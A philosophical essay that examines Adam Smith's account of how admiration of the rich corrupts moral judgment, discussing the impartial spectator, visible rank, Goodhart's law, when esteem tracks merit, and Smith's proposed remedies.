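Even if Smith's answer worked for infanticide, it would not work for admiration of wealth. He can criticise the Athenians by appealing to a nearly universal love of children, which custom had overpowered in Athens. But he finds admiration for the rich in all ages and traces it to the way the human imagination works, so he cannot dismiss it as a local custom. Nor can he say that a society could not survive with it, since he thinks it necessary to the order of society. *On Three Defenses of Sentimentalism* (Iwasa, 2013) argues that moral sentiments alone cannot identify appropriate morals, and considers the defence that some of these sentiments are universal. That defence may fail because, if Smith is right about admiration for wealth,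 a feeling can mislead people even when nearly everyone has it.

### The reply from the impartial spectator

Smith's standard, however, is what the impartial spectator would feel, regardless of what most people feel. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* explains how such a spectator could find a whole society mistaken. Conscience begins as a spectator who applies local rules fairly, so a slaveholder might deal justly with other slaveholders. It becomes less local in stages, as the slaveholder learns more about the people he has enslaved and imagines himself in their situation, then imagines being one of them, and finally counts their interests equally with his own. Ben-Moshe's example is John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. Newton had lived among Africans and used what he knew of them to refute the excuses people in England made for the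 slave trade.

Other scholars disagree about how far conscience can free itself from its origins. The economist Amartya Sen recommended Smith's spectator as a cure for parochial ideas of justice. David Golemboski objects, in *The impartiality of Smith's spectator* (2018), that the spectator is a product of socialisation and passes on conventional norms. Richardson (2021), in *Adam Smith and the Problem of Parochialism*, answers that people also mix with outsiders and can revise their shared prejudices as a result. This answer is reasonable for prejudices confined to one town or country, but weaker for admiration of wealth, because outsiders admire the rich too. Travel might change which marks of rank a person admires without reducing the admiration.

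The impartial spectator is most useful to Smith when observers break their own rules. People who condemn a labourer for getting drunk already believe that drunkenness is wrong. To criticise their indulgence towards a drunken lord, the spectator only has to apply the same standard to both men. Ben-Moshe admits that the theory presupposes a commitment to impartiality, but considers this a modest assumption because even slaveholders expect impartial treatment from one another.

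The spectator must also know the facts, and much of the admiration rests on a factual error. People admire a king partly because they imagine that he lives in bliss, and he does not. Smith can therefore discount the feeling without first assuming that it is immoral. This matters because, as Ben-Moshe notes, the theory would be circular if it defined the right conditions for judging as those that produce the right verdicts.

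Smith admits, however, that people imagine this bliss even when they know better. An observer might therefore know all the facts, have nothing to gain, and still admire the king. Elazar reports that Richard Kleer thought the spectator who admires riches in Smith's story of the poor man's son was the impartial spectator. Elazar rightly objects that this would make the impartial spectator a dubious moral guide, but the objection does not show how Smith can rule the admiration out. Smith has to explain why a habit of imagination that almost everyone shares is a distortion, even though he bases moral judgment on sympathy, which is just as widespread.

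Smith can answer that people do not endorse this admiration when they think about it. Hardly anyone will say outright that a man deserves respect because he is rich, which seems to be the point of Smith's remark about good language. He can therefore call a nearly universal feeling corrupt by a standard that people already hold. People can also use their sounder judgments to correct the others. Clara judges Ben and Anna fairly when money is not involved, and she could learn to judge the owner in the same way.

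This reply justifies Smith in calling the confusion and the double standard corrupt, but it does not show that respect is due *only* to wisdom and virtue. A well-informed and impartial observer would not mistake the owner's remark for wisdom, and would hold the lord to the same rule as the labourer. He might still defer to people of high rank because he believed, as Smith did, that the distinction of ranks keeps society in order, and he would not be making an error of fact or applying a double standard. To maintain that only wisdom and virtue deserve respect, Smith would have to say that deferring to someone's rank is different from respecting the person.

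## Visible rank as a stand-in for hidden merit

Wealth can take the place of merit in people's judgments in at least three ways. Suppose Clara has to decide how far to defer to the owner of her firm. She may reason that fools seldom build successful firms, and treat his money as evidence of ability. She may have no opinion of his ability but follow his instructions anyway, because everyone knows who owns the firm and somebody has to settle disputes. Or his way of life may dazzle her, so that she esteems him as she would a wise man without having inferred that he is wise.

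A statistical proxy is something people can observe and use to estimate something they can't, because the two tend to go together. Wealth is a proxy in this sense only when Clara treats it as evidence of merit. When she obeys the owner because he is the owner, she is following a rule, which can work well even if being the owner is no evidence of merit. Similarly, a baker serves whoever is first in the queue without supposing that this customer needs bread the most. When the owner's life dazzles her, she esteems his wealth in its own right, alongside merit.

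In the 1790 chapter Smith is mainly describing people whom wealth dazzles. He thinks the richer of two equally deserving people nearly always gets more respect. If observers valued wealth only as evidence of merit, it would add nothing once they knew the merit was equal. Observers seldom know anyone's merit exactly, so wealth might still tip the balance as evidence. But Smith's observers also admire the vanity of the great, a fault they can see for themselves. He explains the admiration by saying that onlookers imagine a perfectly happy life, which doesn't involve any inference about character.

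Smith allows that wealth can be evidence of merit. He thinks that ability and decent conduct seldom fail to succeed in ordinary occupations, so a tradesman's modest fortune is some sign of both. But observers also have to infer the fortune itself, from a coat and a carriage. In *Of the Character of Virtue*, the part he wrote for the 1790 edition, Smith says that our standing depends on the advantages we possess "or are supposed to possess". Display does correlate with wealth, but a man can fake it by living beyond his means.

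An observer who mistakes admiration for respect will call the rich man wise, just as someone who treats wealth as evidence of wisdom would. Their responses to new information would distinguish them. If Clara admired the owner because she thought he had built the firm, she should think less of his ability when she learns that he inherited it, but if she admired his way of life, the news gives her no reason to change her mind.

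### The four sources of authority

Smith had already explained in Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* why societies do not rank their members by merit. He names four things that give some people authority over others before any government exists: personal qualities, age, fortune and birth.

Smith argues that bodily strength gives a person little authority, because even a very strong man can force only two weak ones to obey him. Wisdom and virtue can give great authority, but they are "invisible qualities; always disputable, and generally disputed", and he says no society has ever found it convenient to rank people by them. People can't dispute in the same way which of two brothers is older. Smith believed that age was the only basis of rank among the hunting peoples of North America, who had no great differences of fortune.

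Wealth gives the most authority among herdsmen. A Tartar chief whose herds can feed a thousand men has no manufactured goods to spend the surplus on, so he uses it to feed them. Because they depend on him entirely, they obey him in war and accept him as their judge. A man in a commercial country may be far richer and still be unable to command a dozen people, because people pay for nearly everything they get from him, so hardly anyone feels wholly dependent on him. Smith traced the authority of birth to wealth too. All families are equally ancient, so an "old" family is one that has long been rich or powerful. He doubted that any great family had ever owed its fame entirely to inherited wisdom and virtue.

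Hurtado (2025), in *Equality, Wealth, and Power and the Need for Civil Government*, reads Smith as saying that the superiority of birth and fortune tends to disappear in rich commercial societies. Smith's text supports only a weaker claim. He says that few people in such a society depend on any one rich man, but that the authority of fortune is still "very great". If a rich man has great authority over people who don't depend on him, something other than dependence must sustain it. The obvious candidate is the admiration Smith describes in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*.

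### Why Smith thought visible ranks useful

Smith repeated the point about visibility in 1790, in some of the same words. He wrote that nature "has wisely judged" that order would rest more securely on "the plain and palpable difference of birth and fortune" than on differences of wisdom and virtue. Ordinary people can see who is rich and well born, but even the wise sometimes have trouble recognizing wisdom in others.

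Suppose Clara's firm let its wisest member make the decisions. Ben and Anna might each claim to be the wisest, and their colleagues would take sides. Someone would then have to judge between them, and the staff could question that person's wisdom too. Letting the owner decide would end the argument, though it may put a fool in charge. Smith accepted that risk because he thought the peace and order of society mattered more than even the relief of the miserable.

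Smith's argument shows that a society needs a mark of authority that everyone can see, but not that the mark has to be wealth or birth. Age is just as visible by his own account, and so is the result of an election. Smith could answer that people already defer to birth and fortune without being persuaded, an advantage no new rule would have. But that answer relies on how strongly people are already disposed to defer, which visibility only partly explains.

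### The admiration of success

In a later section of Part VI, Smith extends the argument from wealth to success. He says that the presumption of people who think too highly of themselves "dazzles the multitude", and cites the frequent success of ignorant quacks and impostors as proof. The public seems to take a man's visible confidence as evidence of his worth. When high rank, real ability and loud applause support the pretension, even a person of sober judgment may admire him too, especially from a distance. Wise men who know him well often smile at him in private.

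Smith's main example is Julius Caesar, who defeated his rival Pompey at Pharsalia in 48 BC and became master of Rome. If Caesar had lost, Smith says, we would now rank him a little above Catiline, a senator whose plot against the republic had failed fifteen years earlier. We would still acknowledge Caesar's skill in war, the elegance of his writing and his generosity to his enemies. But his ambition would overshadow all of it, and we would call his conduct "extravagant rashness and folly" instead of "heroic magnanimity".

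Some of this difference could be reasonable. Victory is evidence of skill, so an observer should think better of a general who wins. But the result of a battle can't show whether the general was entitled to make war on the laws of his own country. Smith says success hides both the imprudence and the injustice of what such men do, but success could be evidence only against the imprudence.

Another case in Part VI shows how people can admire a real ability and then excuse too much because of it. In 1502 Cesare Borgia, son of the pope, invited four minor Italian rulers to a friendly conference at Senigallia and then had them killed. Smith says the murders did little to discredit him. Machiavelli, Florence's envoy at Borgia's court, described them coolly and was pleased with the skill involved. Smith remarks that great conquerors are at least as unjust as petty thieves but much less foolish,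 and that people regard the conquerors with wonder and the thieves with horror.

In the passage on Caesar, Smith describes success overpowering "every impartial spectator". He says that this spectator's esteem for real merit is steady whether the great man wins or loses, but that his admiration for the man's presumption depends on fortune. Here "impartial spectator" must mean a bystander with no stake in the affair, not the well-informed judge whose verdicts define right conduct.

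Smith calls this influence of fortune a "great disorder in our moral sentiments", but adds that it has its uses. He says that people admire success for the same reason they respect wealth and greatness, and that both attitudes are equally necessary to the order of society. In his view, admiring success makes people submit more readily to rulers they can't resist, including conquerors as brutal as Attila and Tamerlane.

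### Can one disposition be useful and corrupting?

Smith thus says twice, in additions to the same edition, that a disposition which corrupts moral judgment is also necessary. The disposition can be both, because order requires people to agree on whom to obey, while sound moral judgment requires them to esteem those who deserve it. Drivers who obey anyone in a police uniform help keep traffic moving after an accident, but the same deference may harm them if they also believe whatever the officer tells them about their injuries.

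Rasmussen finds the same two sides in Smith's view of economic inequality. He calls inequality "a double-edged sword" because it encourages productivity and political stability but undermines morality and happiness. Hurtado concludes that different degrees of inequality have different consequences. If so, a society might keep enough inequality for order while avoiding the worst corruption. Smith does not say how much that would be, and nothing in his account of admiration suggests a level of inequality that would keep a society stable without misleading its members.

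Order may not need admiration. Soldiers can obey an officer they consider a fool, and Clara can follow the owner's instructions without thinking him wise. If everyone obeyed this way, society might keep its ranks without the corruption that admiration brings. Smith evidently thought the other motives for obedience too weak. Few people obey because they have calculated the public benefit, and the poor have reasons to resist. Smith estimates that for every very rich man there must be at least five hundred poor, whose want and envy would drive them to invade his property if the magistrate did not protect him.

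Smith shows that the disposition to admire the rich and great can be useful, but not that it is necessary. His own examples suggest that habit could secure much of the same obedience. He compares people who submit to an old ruling family with an officer who submits without reluctance to a superior who has always commanded him. The officer need not admire his superior. Smith's defence of admiring conquerors applies only where resistance is hopeless. Where people could remove a bad ruler, the same admiration protects him, as Smith thought it nearly protected James II.

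### A worked example

Smith says that the prudent man studies to understand his subject, "and not merely to persuade other people that he understands it". A small model, which does not come from Smith or his interpreters, can illustrate how someone who wants esteem might divide his effort between understanding a subject and persuading others that he understands it.

A person has 10 units of effort to divide between merit, m, and display, d. A share p of observers notices merit, and the rest notice only display. Esteem from each group rises with the square root of the effort, so the first unit of study or show earns more than the tenth. Total esteem is:

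E = p√m + (1 − p)√d, where m + d = 10

At the best division, moving a little more effort from display to merit no longer raises esteem. A small increase in merit adds esteem at the rate p/(2√m), and the matching cut in display loses it at the rate (1 − p)/(2√d). Setting the two rates equal gives √d/√m = (1 − p)/p, and therefore:

m = 10p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

| Share of observers who notice merit | Effort on merit | Effort on display | Esteem from others |
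|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 2.61 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.24 |
| 0.4 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 2.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 2.61 |
| 0.2, with self-approval | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.24 |

The person wants esteem just as much in each of the first four rows, and only the audience differs. His effort shifts more sharply than the audience does because the formula squares the shares. When a fifth of observers notice merit, he puts only about a seventeenth of his effort into it.

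The last row adds a term for the love of praiseworthiness. Suppose the person also gets 0.6√m of satisfaction from knowing that he deserves approval. With p at 0.2, the total weight on √m becomes 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, the same as the weight on √d, so he divides his effort equally. He gives up about 14 per cent of the esteem he could have had from others.

This remedy works only if he approves of the right thing in himself. If he has absorbed his society's admiration for wealth, as Elazar thinks people may, the extra 0.6 applies to display, and his effort on merit falls to about 0.2 units.

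The person could also care more about some observers than others. Smith says a truly wise man gets more satisfaction from the considered approval of one wise man than from the applause of ten thousand ignorant admirers. In an example he gives, the philosopher Parmenides kept reading his discourse aloud after everyone but Plato had left, and said Plato was audience enough. In the model, with p at 0.2 and no self-approval, the person would divide his effort equally if he valued the esteem of each discerning observer four times as much as anyone else's.

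The person splits his effort between merit and display because the model assumes that esteem rises with the square root of effort. If esteem rose in direct proportion to effort, he would put everything into merit when p was above one half and everything into display when it was below. The model also gives everyone the same 10 units, although a duke inherits his display. It makes merit and display compete for effort, although Smith thinks that in most occupations the same work brings both respect and a fair income. Each observer in the model notices either merit or display, whereas most of Smith's respond to both, and a discerning observer might think less of someone for showing off. The model also keeps the share p fixed, though people surrounded by display may learn to look for it.

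### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops measuring well once people pursue it as a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone tries to use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. It describes a "regulator" who cannot fully observe a goal and so acts on a proxy. In Smith's case, the regulator would be the public, the goal honouring merit, and the proxy wealth.

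In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high value of the proxy also selects for noise. If Clara picks the richest merchant in town as the ablest, she has probably also picked one of the luckiest. Suppose that ability and luck are independent, contribute equally to fortune, and each follow a bell curve. Then a merchant whose fortune is four units above average will, on average, be only two units above average in ability. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and treats this variant as the easiest to handle, since an observer can allow for the noise. But Clara still can't tell which merchants were lucky, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid the effect altogether.

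The extremal variant occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it. A wind gauge, for instance, may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Someone who had learned among tradesmen that fortune goes with good conduct would make this kind of error by applying the rule to courtiers.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that pursuing a measure too far can be either useless for the goal or harmful to it, depending on how often very large gaps between the two occur. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), pursuing the measure remains useful when extreme values are more common in the goal than in the gap. Wealth looks like the opposite case. Hurtado quotes Smith's view that people differ in natural talent much less than we suppose, whereas inherited fortunes differ enormously. The very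 richest people are therefore more likely to have had an extraordinary inheritance than extraordinary talent.

In the causal variant, the regulator's own action breaks the link between measure and goal. A teacher who raises her pupils' grades does not teach them anything by doing so. A king who gave titles to his favourites would make titles worse evidence of service. Smith's public mostly watches and admires, so this variant hardly applies to it.

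The adversarial variant involves other people with aims of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the story, possibly a legend, that the British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Like the breeders, the man who lives beyond his means to look rich produces what earns the reward but not what the reward was for. Of the four variants, this is the closest to Smith's account of people who seek esteem. But the authorities wanted to get rid of snakes, while a crowd that admires a duke isn't trying to achieve anything.

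Goodhart's law therefore covers only part of Smith's case. All four variants of the law assume that someone relied on a measure because it was related to a goal. Observers who are simply dazzled by wealth never used it to measure merit, so no measure has failed when they admire a duke. Better information about merit would help people who rely on wealth as evidence, but it would do much less for people who prefer the rich even when merits are equal. The person in the model shifts his effort toward display whenever display earns more esteem, whether observers take it as evidence of merit or just enjoy it.

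The law fits more closely when the measure is approval itself. Someone who wants to deserve respect can't easily judge his own worth, and may treat other people's approval as evidence of it. Suppose a fifth of his observers notice merit, and he starts by dividing his effort equally, then makes whatever changes win him more approval. By the time he reaches the division that wins the most, approval has risen by about 17 per cent and his effort on merit has fallen by nearly nine tenths. If he still judges himself by approval, he will think he has improved.

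## Which judges and which societies make the error worse

The share of observers who notice merit varies across society. In *Of the Corruption of Our Moral Sentiments*, Smith contrasts the middling and lower ranks, where people usually have to deserve respect to get it, with the courts of princes, where they get it by pleasing someone powerful.

### Tradesmen and courtiers

Smith says that in the middling and lower ranks, the roads to virtue and fortune are "in most cases, very nearly the same". He gives four reasons, which can be illustrated with a joiner in a market town. The joiner needs real skill, because customers won't come back if his chairs break. He depends on the good opinion of his neighbours and equals, who will stop hiring him if he drinks or cheats. He can never become great enough to be above the law. And he hopes only for the fortune a joiner can reasonably expect. Smith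 mentions this last reason in passing, but his argument needs it, because a joiner who wanted a duke's income could not get it by making good chairs.

Smith concludes that honesty is almost always the best policy for such people. Since they make up most of mankind, he expects "a considerable degree of virtue" in society. He admits that people with ability sometimes succeed without good conduct, but he thinks habitual imprudence or injustice will always cloud even splendid abilities.

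The virtue Smith expects is fairly modest. Hill (2006), in *Adam Smith and the Theme of Corruption*, lists qualities Smith thought commercial life encouraged, including frugality, sobriety, punctuality and industry, and observes that a person could have them all without being generous. Hill also quotes Smith's lectures, in which a dealer keeps his promises because he "is afraid of losing his character". The joiner's customers reward him for honest dealing whatever his motive. They can't tell whether he wants to deserve their trust or only wants their orders, and his motive makes little difference while they are watching him.

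People judge the joiner's lapses more strictly than a lord's, a double standard that Smith complains of in the same chapter. This is unfair to the joiner, as Hill notes, but it gives him a strong reason to stay sober and probably helps to keep him honest.

At court, success depends on the favour of "ignorant, presumptuous, and proud superiors". Smith says such people value the ability to please more than the ability to serve. In quiet times a prince wants only to be amused, and he imagines that he hardly needs anyone's services, or that the people who amuse him could serve him well enough. The flatterers who succeed at court despise the virtues of a statesman or a soldier.

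Smith's example is the Duke of Sully, who had been a minister of Henry IV of France. Henry's son, Louis XIII, called the old man to court for advice in an emergency, and Sully noticed the favourites whispering and smiling at his unfashionable appearance. He told Louis that whenever Henry had consulted him, "he ordered the buffoons of the court to retire into the antechamber".

The story also shows that a superior can be a good judge. Henry ranked as far above Sully as Louis did, but he wanted advice and knew who could give it. Louis also wanted advice once there was an emergency, but by then his court was full of people who had won their places by being agreeable and had no reason to want a man like Sully to succeed.

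### When esteem follows merit

Smith says that success at court does not depend on "the esteem of intelligent and well-informed equals". Together with his remarks on neighbours and the law, this suggests that esteem tracks merit only when the judges are well informed, are roughly the equals of the person they judge, and can punish bad conduct. Smith doesn't state this as a rule, and it needs some qualification.

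Surgeons see how a hospital anaesthetist's patients do, nurses read her charts, and other anaesthetists take over her cases at the end of a shift. A licensing board can end her career. Her colleagues may like her for her jokes, but they won't think her a good doctor if her patients keep having complications.

Now suppose a famous singer hires her as a private doctor. He sleeps badly and asks for an anaesthetic every night. He can't judge the risk, he pays her whole income, and he can easily replace her with somebody more obliging. His assistants and driver also depend on him, so they are unlikely to report what they see. The licensing board has the same powers as before but doesn't know there is anything to investigate. The doctor is as skilled as before, but she now earns approval by agreeing to what her patient asks.

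The singer's other staff have to be good at their jobs. He may know nothing about acoustics, but if the sound engineer makes a mistake, the microphone goes dead in front of twenty thousand people. A judge who is neither informed nor an equal can still reward merit when bad work quickly hurts him. So the word "only" in the general claim is too strong.

Informed and equal judges are not always enough either. In the chapter "Of the Expenses of the Sovereign or Commonwealth" in *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith considers a college whose teachers answer only to one another. They are equals who know the work and have the power to discipline a colleague. Smith expects each of them to let the others neglect their duties so long as he may neglect his own. He says that most of the professors at Oxford, where he had been an unhappy student, had "given up altogether even the pretence of teaching". This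 harmed the students, who had no say in it. Smith was equally suspicious of merchants, who may deal honestly with one another while plotting to raise prices for everybody else.

These cases suggest another condition: the judges should lose something when merit is missing. The joiner's customers do, because they have to sit on his chairs. Oxford professors lost nothing when a colleague stopped lecturing, and a prince in peacetime loses nothing, or thinks he loses nothing, by promoting an amusing fool.

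It also helps if no single judge is indispensable. Hill quotes Smith's observation that a tradesman earns his living from a hundred or a thousand customers, so he is obliged to them all but "not absolutely dependent" on any one of them. He can risk offending a customer who wants bad advice, whereas a courtier depends on a single patron.

People who are watched closely may still be at a disadvantage. Collins points out that mistaken judgments also arise in intimate settings, and that people who receive public assistance may face closer scrutiny than politicians do. Officials know a great deal about these people and can cut off their income, but the officials are not their equals and seldom suffer for misjudging them. Neighbours also make mistakes, as when they envy a friend's sudden but deserved success.

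This helps explain an apparent inconsistency in the chapter. Smith says that most people live where merit usually succeeds, and also that "the great mob of mankind" worships wealth. The people who judge the joiner fairly are largely the same people who worship the duke. They have paid for the joiner's chest and know whether its drawers stick. They know little about the duke beyond his carriage, and they lose nothing by thinking too well of him. They may still respect a rich joiner more than an equally good poor one, as Smith says almost everyone does, but they have good reason to limit the difference.

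### Does commercial society cause it?

Smith published the chapter when Britain was growing rich through trade, and scholars disagree about whether he blamed commerce for the corruption he describes. Much of the disagreement concerns the Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, whose *Discourse on Inequality* appeared in 1755. Rousseau imagined the first humans as solitary, peaceful and capable of pity. He argued that when people came to own property and depend on one another's work, they began to crave and compete for esteem, and learned to seem good instead of being good. Smith reviewed the book in 1756 and translated three long passages from it.

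The desire for recognition cannot be the whole explanation of the corruption Smith describes, because it produces punctual tradesmen as well as fawning courtiers. Liu reports that Ryan Hanley and Elizabeth Anderson read Smith as sharing Rousseau's view that the love of recognition is both the passion that drives commercial societies and the source of their corruption. Smith does say that "the great objects of ambition" are to deserve, acquire and enjoy other people's respect. But the joiner wants respect as much as the courtier does, and the desire helps to keep him honest. *Competition and Justice in Adam Smith* (Jütten, 2023) describes competition in commercial society as harnessing this desire.

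Hanley argues that Smith's idea of the love of praiseworthiness answers Rousseau, because people who want to deserve approval do not depend wholly on the opinion of others. A post on Patheos also quotes his view that Smith considered the inequality of precommercial societies "infinitely more pernicious" than that of commercial ones.

The historian John Robertson goes further than Hanley and thinks the 1790 chapter finally concedes Rousseau's point about commercial society. Sagar disagrees in *Smith and Rousseau, after Hume and Mandeville*. Smith says in the chapter's second sentence that moralists "in all ages" have made this complaint, so if he had Rousseau in mind, he was denying that Rousseau had said anything new. Sagar also argues that Smith first used the distinction between praise and praiseworthiness against Bernard Mandeville, who in *The Fable of the Bees* had traced apparently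 virtuous conduct to vanity. Smith was already answering Mandeville this way in 1759.

Douglass (2017) explains in *Morality and Sociability in Commercial Society* that Smith's review traced Rousseau's system to the second volume of Mandeville's *Fable*. According to Smith, both writers held that cunning and powerful people had invented the laws of justice to protect their own unjust superiority. Smith's own account of rank is very different, since his labourer admires a lord without having to be tricked into it. Douglass nevertheless concludes that Smith only partly escaped Mandeville, and that his analysis of commercial society owes more to Mandeville than he acknowledged.

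Sagar is right that Smith did not think commerce had created the disposition to admire the rich. Smith calls it the "most universal" cause of corruption, and his examples include Julius Caesar as well as the French court. According to *Skjönsberg on Sagar's Adam Smith Reconsidered* (2022), Sagar adds in his later book that Smith knew inequality was very prominent in societies before commerce.

A universal cause may still do more harm in some places than in others, and Sagar accepts a version of this. He argues that Smith's real worry is "a specifically and narrowly political one", about powerful people who profit from bad conduct and whose flatterers make it worse. He thinks virtue and fortune mostly go together in ordinary life, so Rousseau's fear for everybody is misplaced.

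In Smith's chapter, the error also affects people with no political power. He says that most people are proud to imitate the great in the very qualities that dishonour them, and he describes a poor man who ruins himself to look rich. The middling ranks may be fairly safe from the temptation to commit crimes for advancement, but they still admire and copy the wrong people.

Rasmussen blames extreme inequality for distorting people's sympathies. The contrast between tradesmen and courtiers partly supports this reading, since esteem works best among equals. Smith's account of hunting peoples also supports it a little, because people without great fortunes cannot mistake a fortune for merit. But a joiner may live in the same unequal kingdom as the courtier, and Smith still expects the joiner's neighbours to judge him tolerably well. The courtier is worse off because he depends on one great man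 for his place. Extreme inequality seems to do its damage by making some people dependent on the rich and by giving everyone else more splendid lives to daydream about. Smith describes both effects but doesn't say how unequal a society must be before either becomes serious.

Hill, writing ten years before Rasmussen, concluded that systemic inequality "does not seem to have bothered Smith". On Hill's reading, Smith blamed corruption on obstacles to free exchange and independence, including monopolies, restrictive apprenticeship laws and the remains of feudal dependence, and thought more commerce would cure most of it. Smith said in his lectures that nothing corrupts the mind so much as dependency. A royal favourite is dependent in the same way as a feudal lord's retainer, but a tradesman with a hundred customers is not.

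But dependency does not explain why people who depend on nobody admire the rich, and Smith says that most admirers of the rich expect nothing from them. The joiner might owe no lord any money and still admire the carriage. Hill's account fits *The Wealth of Nations* better than it fits this chapter, where Smith never mentions monopolies or apprenticeships. Hill is right that Smith did not propose to abolish ranks, but it is hard to argue that inequality didn't bother him, since he wrote that admiring the rich and despising the poor was the greatest cause of moral corruption.

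Liu reads the chapter as being about the difficulty of knowing what our respect is for, which explains why neighbours judge better than distant admirers. Smith blames the confusion of the two kinds of respect on inattention, and the joiner's customers have to pay attention to his work. The reading is less helpful about the court, because the favourites who smiled at Sully had him in front of them, and understanding better why they admired one another would not have made them want his advice. Smith also says that respect is due only to wisdom and virtue and calls the departure from this rule a corruption, so it is difficult to accept Liu's claim that Smith does not call either road to respect strictly better.

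Together, the passages suggest that Smith thought people everywhere are inclined to admire wealth, but judge merit much better when they know the work, suffer when it is done badly, and do not need the favour of the person they are judging. A commercial society can reduce the error by giving more people many customers in place of one master, but it can also produce larger fortunes for them to admire.

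### Smith's remedies

*The Protection of the Rich Against the Poor* (Harris, 2021) argues that Smith would not have wanted people to admire the great any less. According to Harris, Smith thought that government always protects the rich against the poor and rests chiefly on an instinctive deference to authority, so he can't have wished to weaken that deference in ordinary people. Smith's chapter fits this view, since it calls the disposition to admire the rich necessary and proposes no reform. But people can obey without admiring, so Smith could consistently have wanted better moral judgment and the same obedience. Several proposals in his other writings would have improved judgment, though he did not offer them as cures for the admiration of wealth.

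In *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith describes a labourer who moves from his village to a great city. In the village he has a reputation to lose, because his neighbours pay attention to his conduct. In the city he is "sunk in obscurity and darkness". Nobody notices how he behaves, so he is likely to stop caring about it himself. Smith thinks he can best escape this obscurity by joining a small religious congregation. The other members will watch his conduct to protect the congregation's reputation, and they can expel him if he causes a scandal. Smith considers expulsion a very severe punishment even when it has no legal consequences.

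The congregation thus supplies nearly everything Smith found in the joiner's town: judges who know the man, are more or less his equals, lose by his misconduct, and can punish it. It also gives a poor member some of the attention that the poor usually go without. But it rewards whatever its members approve of. Smith admits that the morals of small sects are often "disagreeably rigorous and unsocial", and Hill notes that he thought religious zeal seriously corrupted moral judgment. Smith hoped that, if the state favoured no sect, there would be hundreds or thousands of them, each too small to disturb the public. He also wanted people of middling rank and above to study science and philosophy, and everybody to have plenty of plays, music and dancing.

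Joining a congregation would barely change how outsiders regard the labourer, and it would not change how he regards a duke. Smith says in the same discussion that a man of rank already has a large society watching everything he does. He dares not disgrace himself, so he keeps strictly to the code that society prescribes for people like him. But people of fashion have a loose code, and they readily forgive extravagance and a good deal of drinking. More scrutiny would make him follow that code more carefully, but it would not improve the code.

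Smith's proposals for public education would reach more people. He thought that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations loses the habit of using his mind, and with it the ability to judge many of the ordinary duties of private life. He therefore wanted the state to set up a small school in every parish, with fees that a common labourer could afford, to teach reading, writing and arithmetic, and some geometry and mechanics if possible. The public would pay only part of the schoolmaster's salary, because Smith thought a master paid wholly or mainly by the public would soon neglect his work, as he believed had happened at Oxford. Everyone would have to pass an examination before setting up in a trade in a town.

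Educated people might be better judges of a tradesman or a preacher, but Smith does not suggest that they would admire rank any less. He thought they would feel more respectable themselves, expect more respect from their lawful superiors, and so be readier to respect those superiors in return. That fits Harris's view of Smith's politics. Learning to read and do arithmetic also seems unlikely to correct the mistake, since avoiding it, in Smith's words, "requires no very nice discernment", and courtiers made it even though they could read.

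The law restrains the great more directly. Hill argues that, for Smith, moral feeling alone could not control corruption among the powerful, because much of it was both legal and normal, and that he wanted to change the rules that made it profitable. For instance, judges took improper gifts when the rules about court fees were vague. Skjönsberg reports that, on Sagar's account, Smith admired features of the English constitution such as independent judges and Parliament's power to impeach the king's ministers. Such institutions remove one difference between a courtier and a joiner by making both subject to the law. They can stop a great man from robbing people, but his potential victims may still admire him.

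Smith also has advice that an individual could follow even at court. In Part VI of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, he says that we compare ourselves with two standards. One is exact propriety and perfection, as far as each of us can conceive of it. The other is the level that most of our friends and rivals reach. A wise man attends mainly to the first, and seeing how far he falls short of it keeps him modest even when he is better than the people around him. A man who attends mainly to the second may become insufferably arrogant, even if he is truly superior to his companions.

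Smith illustrates the difference with two French writers. The poet Boileau often remarked that great men always find something lacking in what they have written. Santeuil, who wrote Latin verses, told him that he was always completely satisfied with his. Boileau replied that Santeuil was certainly the only great man who ever had been.

The higher standard doesn't depend on other people's applause, so it could protect a courtier whose companions all praise him for the wrong things. But Smith expects only the wise and virtuous to give it their main attention, and it corrects their opinion of themselves more than their opinion of the rich and great. The standard is an idea of perfection, which Smith says each of us forms slowly by observing other people's character and conduct as well as our own. A young man who grew up at court and saw mostly favourites succeed would have poor examples to learn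 it from.

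## What the pursuit of esteem through wealth does to a person

Smith ends his 1790 chapter with several people who seek respect through wealth: a vain man, a poor man who wants to pass for rich, and a candidate for high office. He takes the cases roughly in order of seriousness, and one person could pass from each to the next, though Smith doesn't say that anyone goes through them all. Many people who copy how the rich dress never do anything worse. Suppose Tom has just joined the firm where Ben and Anna work. He is honest and fairly good at his job, and he wants his colleagues to respect him.

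### Copying the great

Smith explains fashion by our tendency to imitate people we admire. Because we admire the rich, their dress, conversation and manners become fashionable, and so do their vices. Tom's colleagues admire the firm's owner, who takes three-hour lunches and boasts that he never reads a report. Tom starts taking long lunches too, because he looks up to the owner and believes these habits are part of what makes the owner impressive. Smith says that we are not satisfied with merely being admired for what other people are admired for, and must at least believe that we deserve it. Tom has this ordinary desire to deserve respect, but he has copied habits that don't deserve it.

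The next stage is pretence. Smith says that vain men often put on "airs of a fashionable profligacy" that they don't approve of and may not even be guilty of. They are also ashamed of unfashionable virtues, which they respect and practise in secret. Tom tells the office that he spent the weekend drinking, when he was actually looking after his father. He now wants praise for something he doesn't think praiseworthy. He knows what deserves respect, and his love of praiseworthiness still shows in what he does at home, but in front of his colleagues he acts on what he thinks they will respect.

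Smith writes elsewhere that the desire for approval, on its own, could only have led people "to the affectation of virtue, and to the concealment of vice". The same desire leads Tom to affect a vice and conceal a virtue, because its effect depends on what the audience admires. Smith says that there are hypocrites of wealth and greatness as well as of religion and virtue. Unlike a religious hypocrite, Tom is so far better than he looks. He mostly harms his listeners, who may believe him and copy him.

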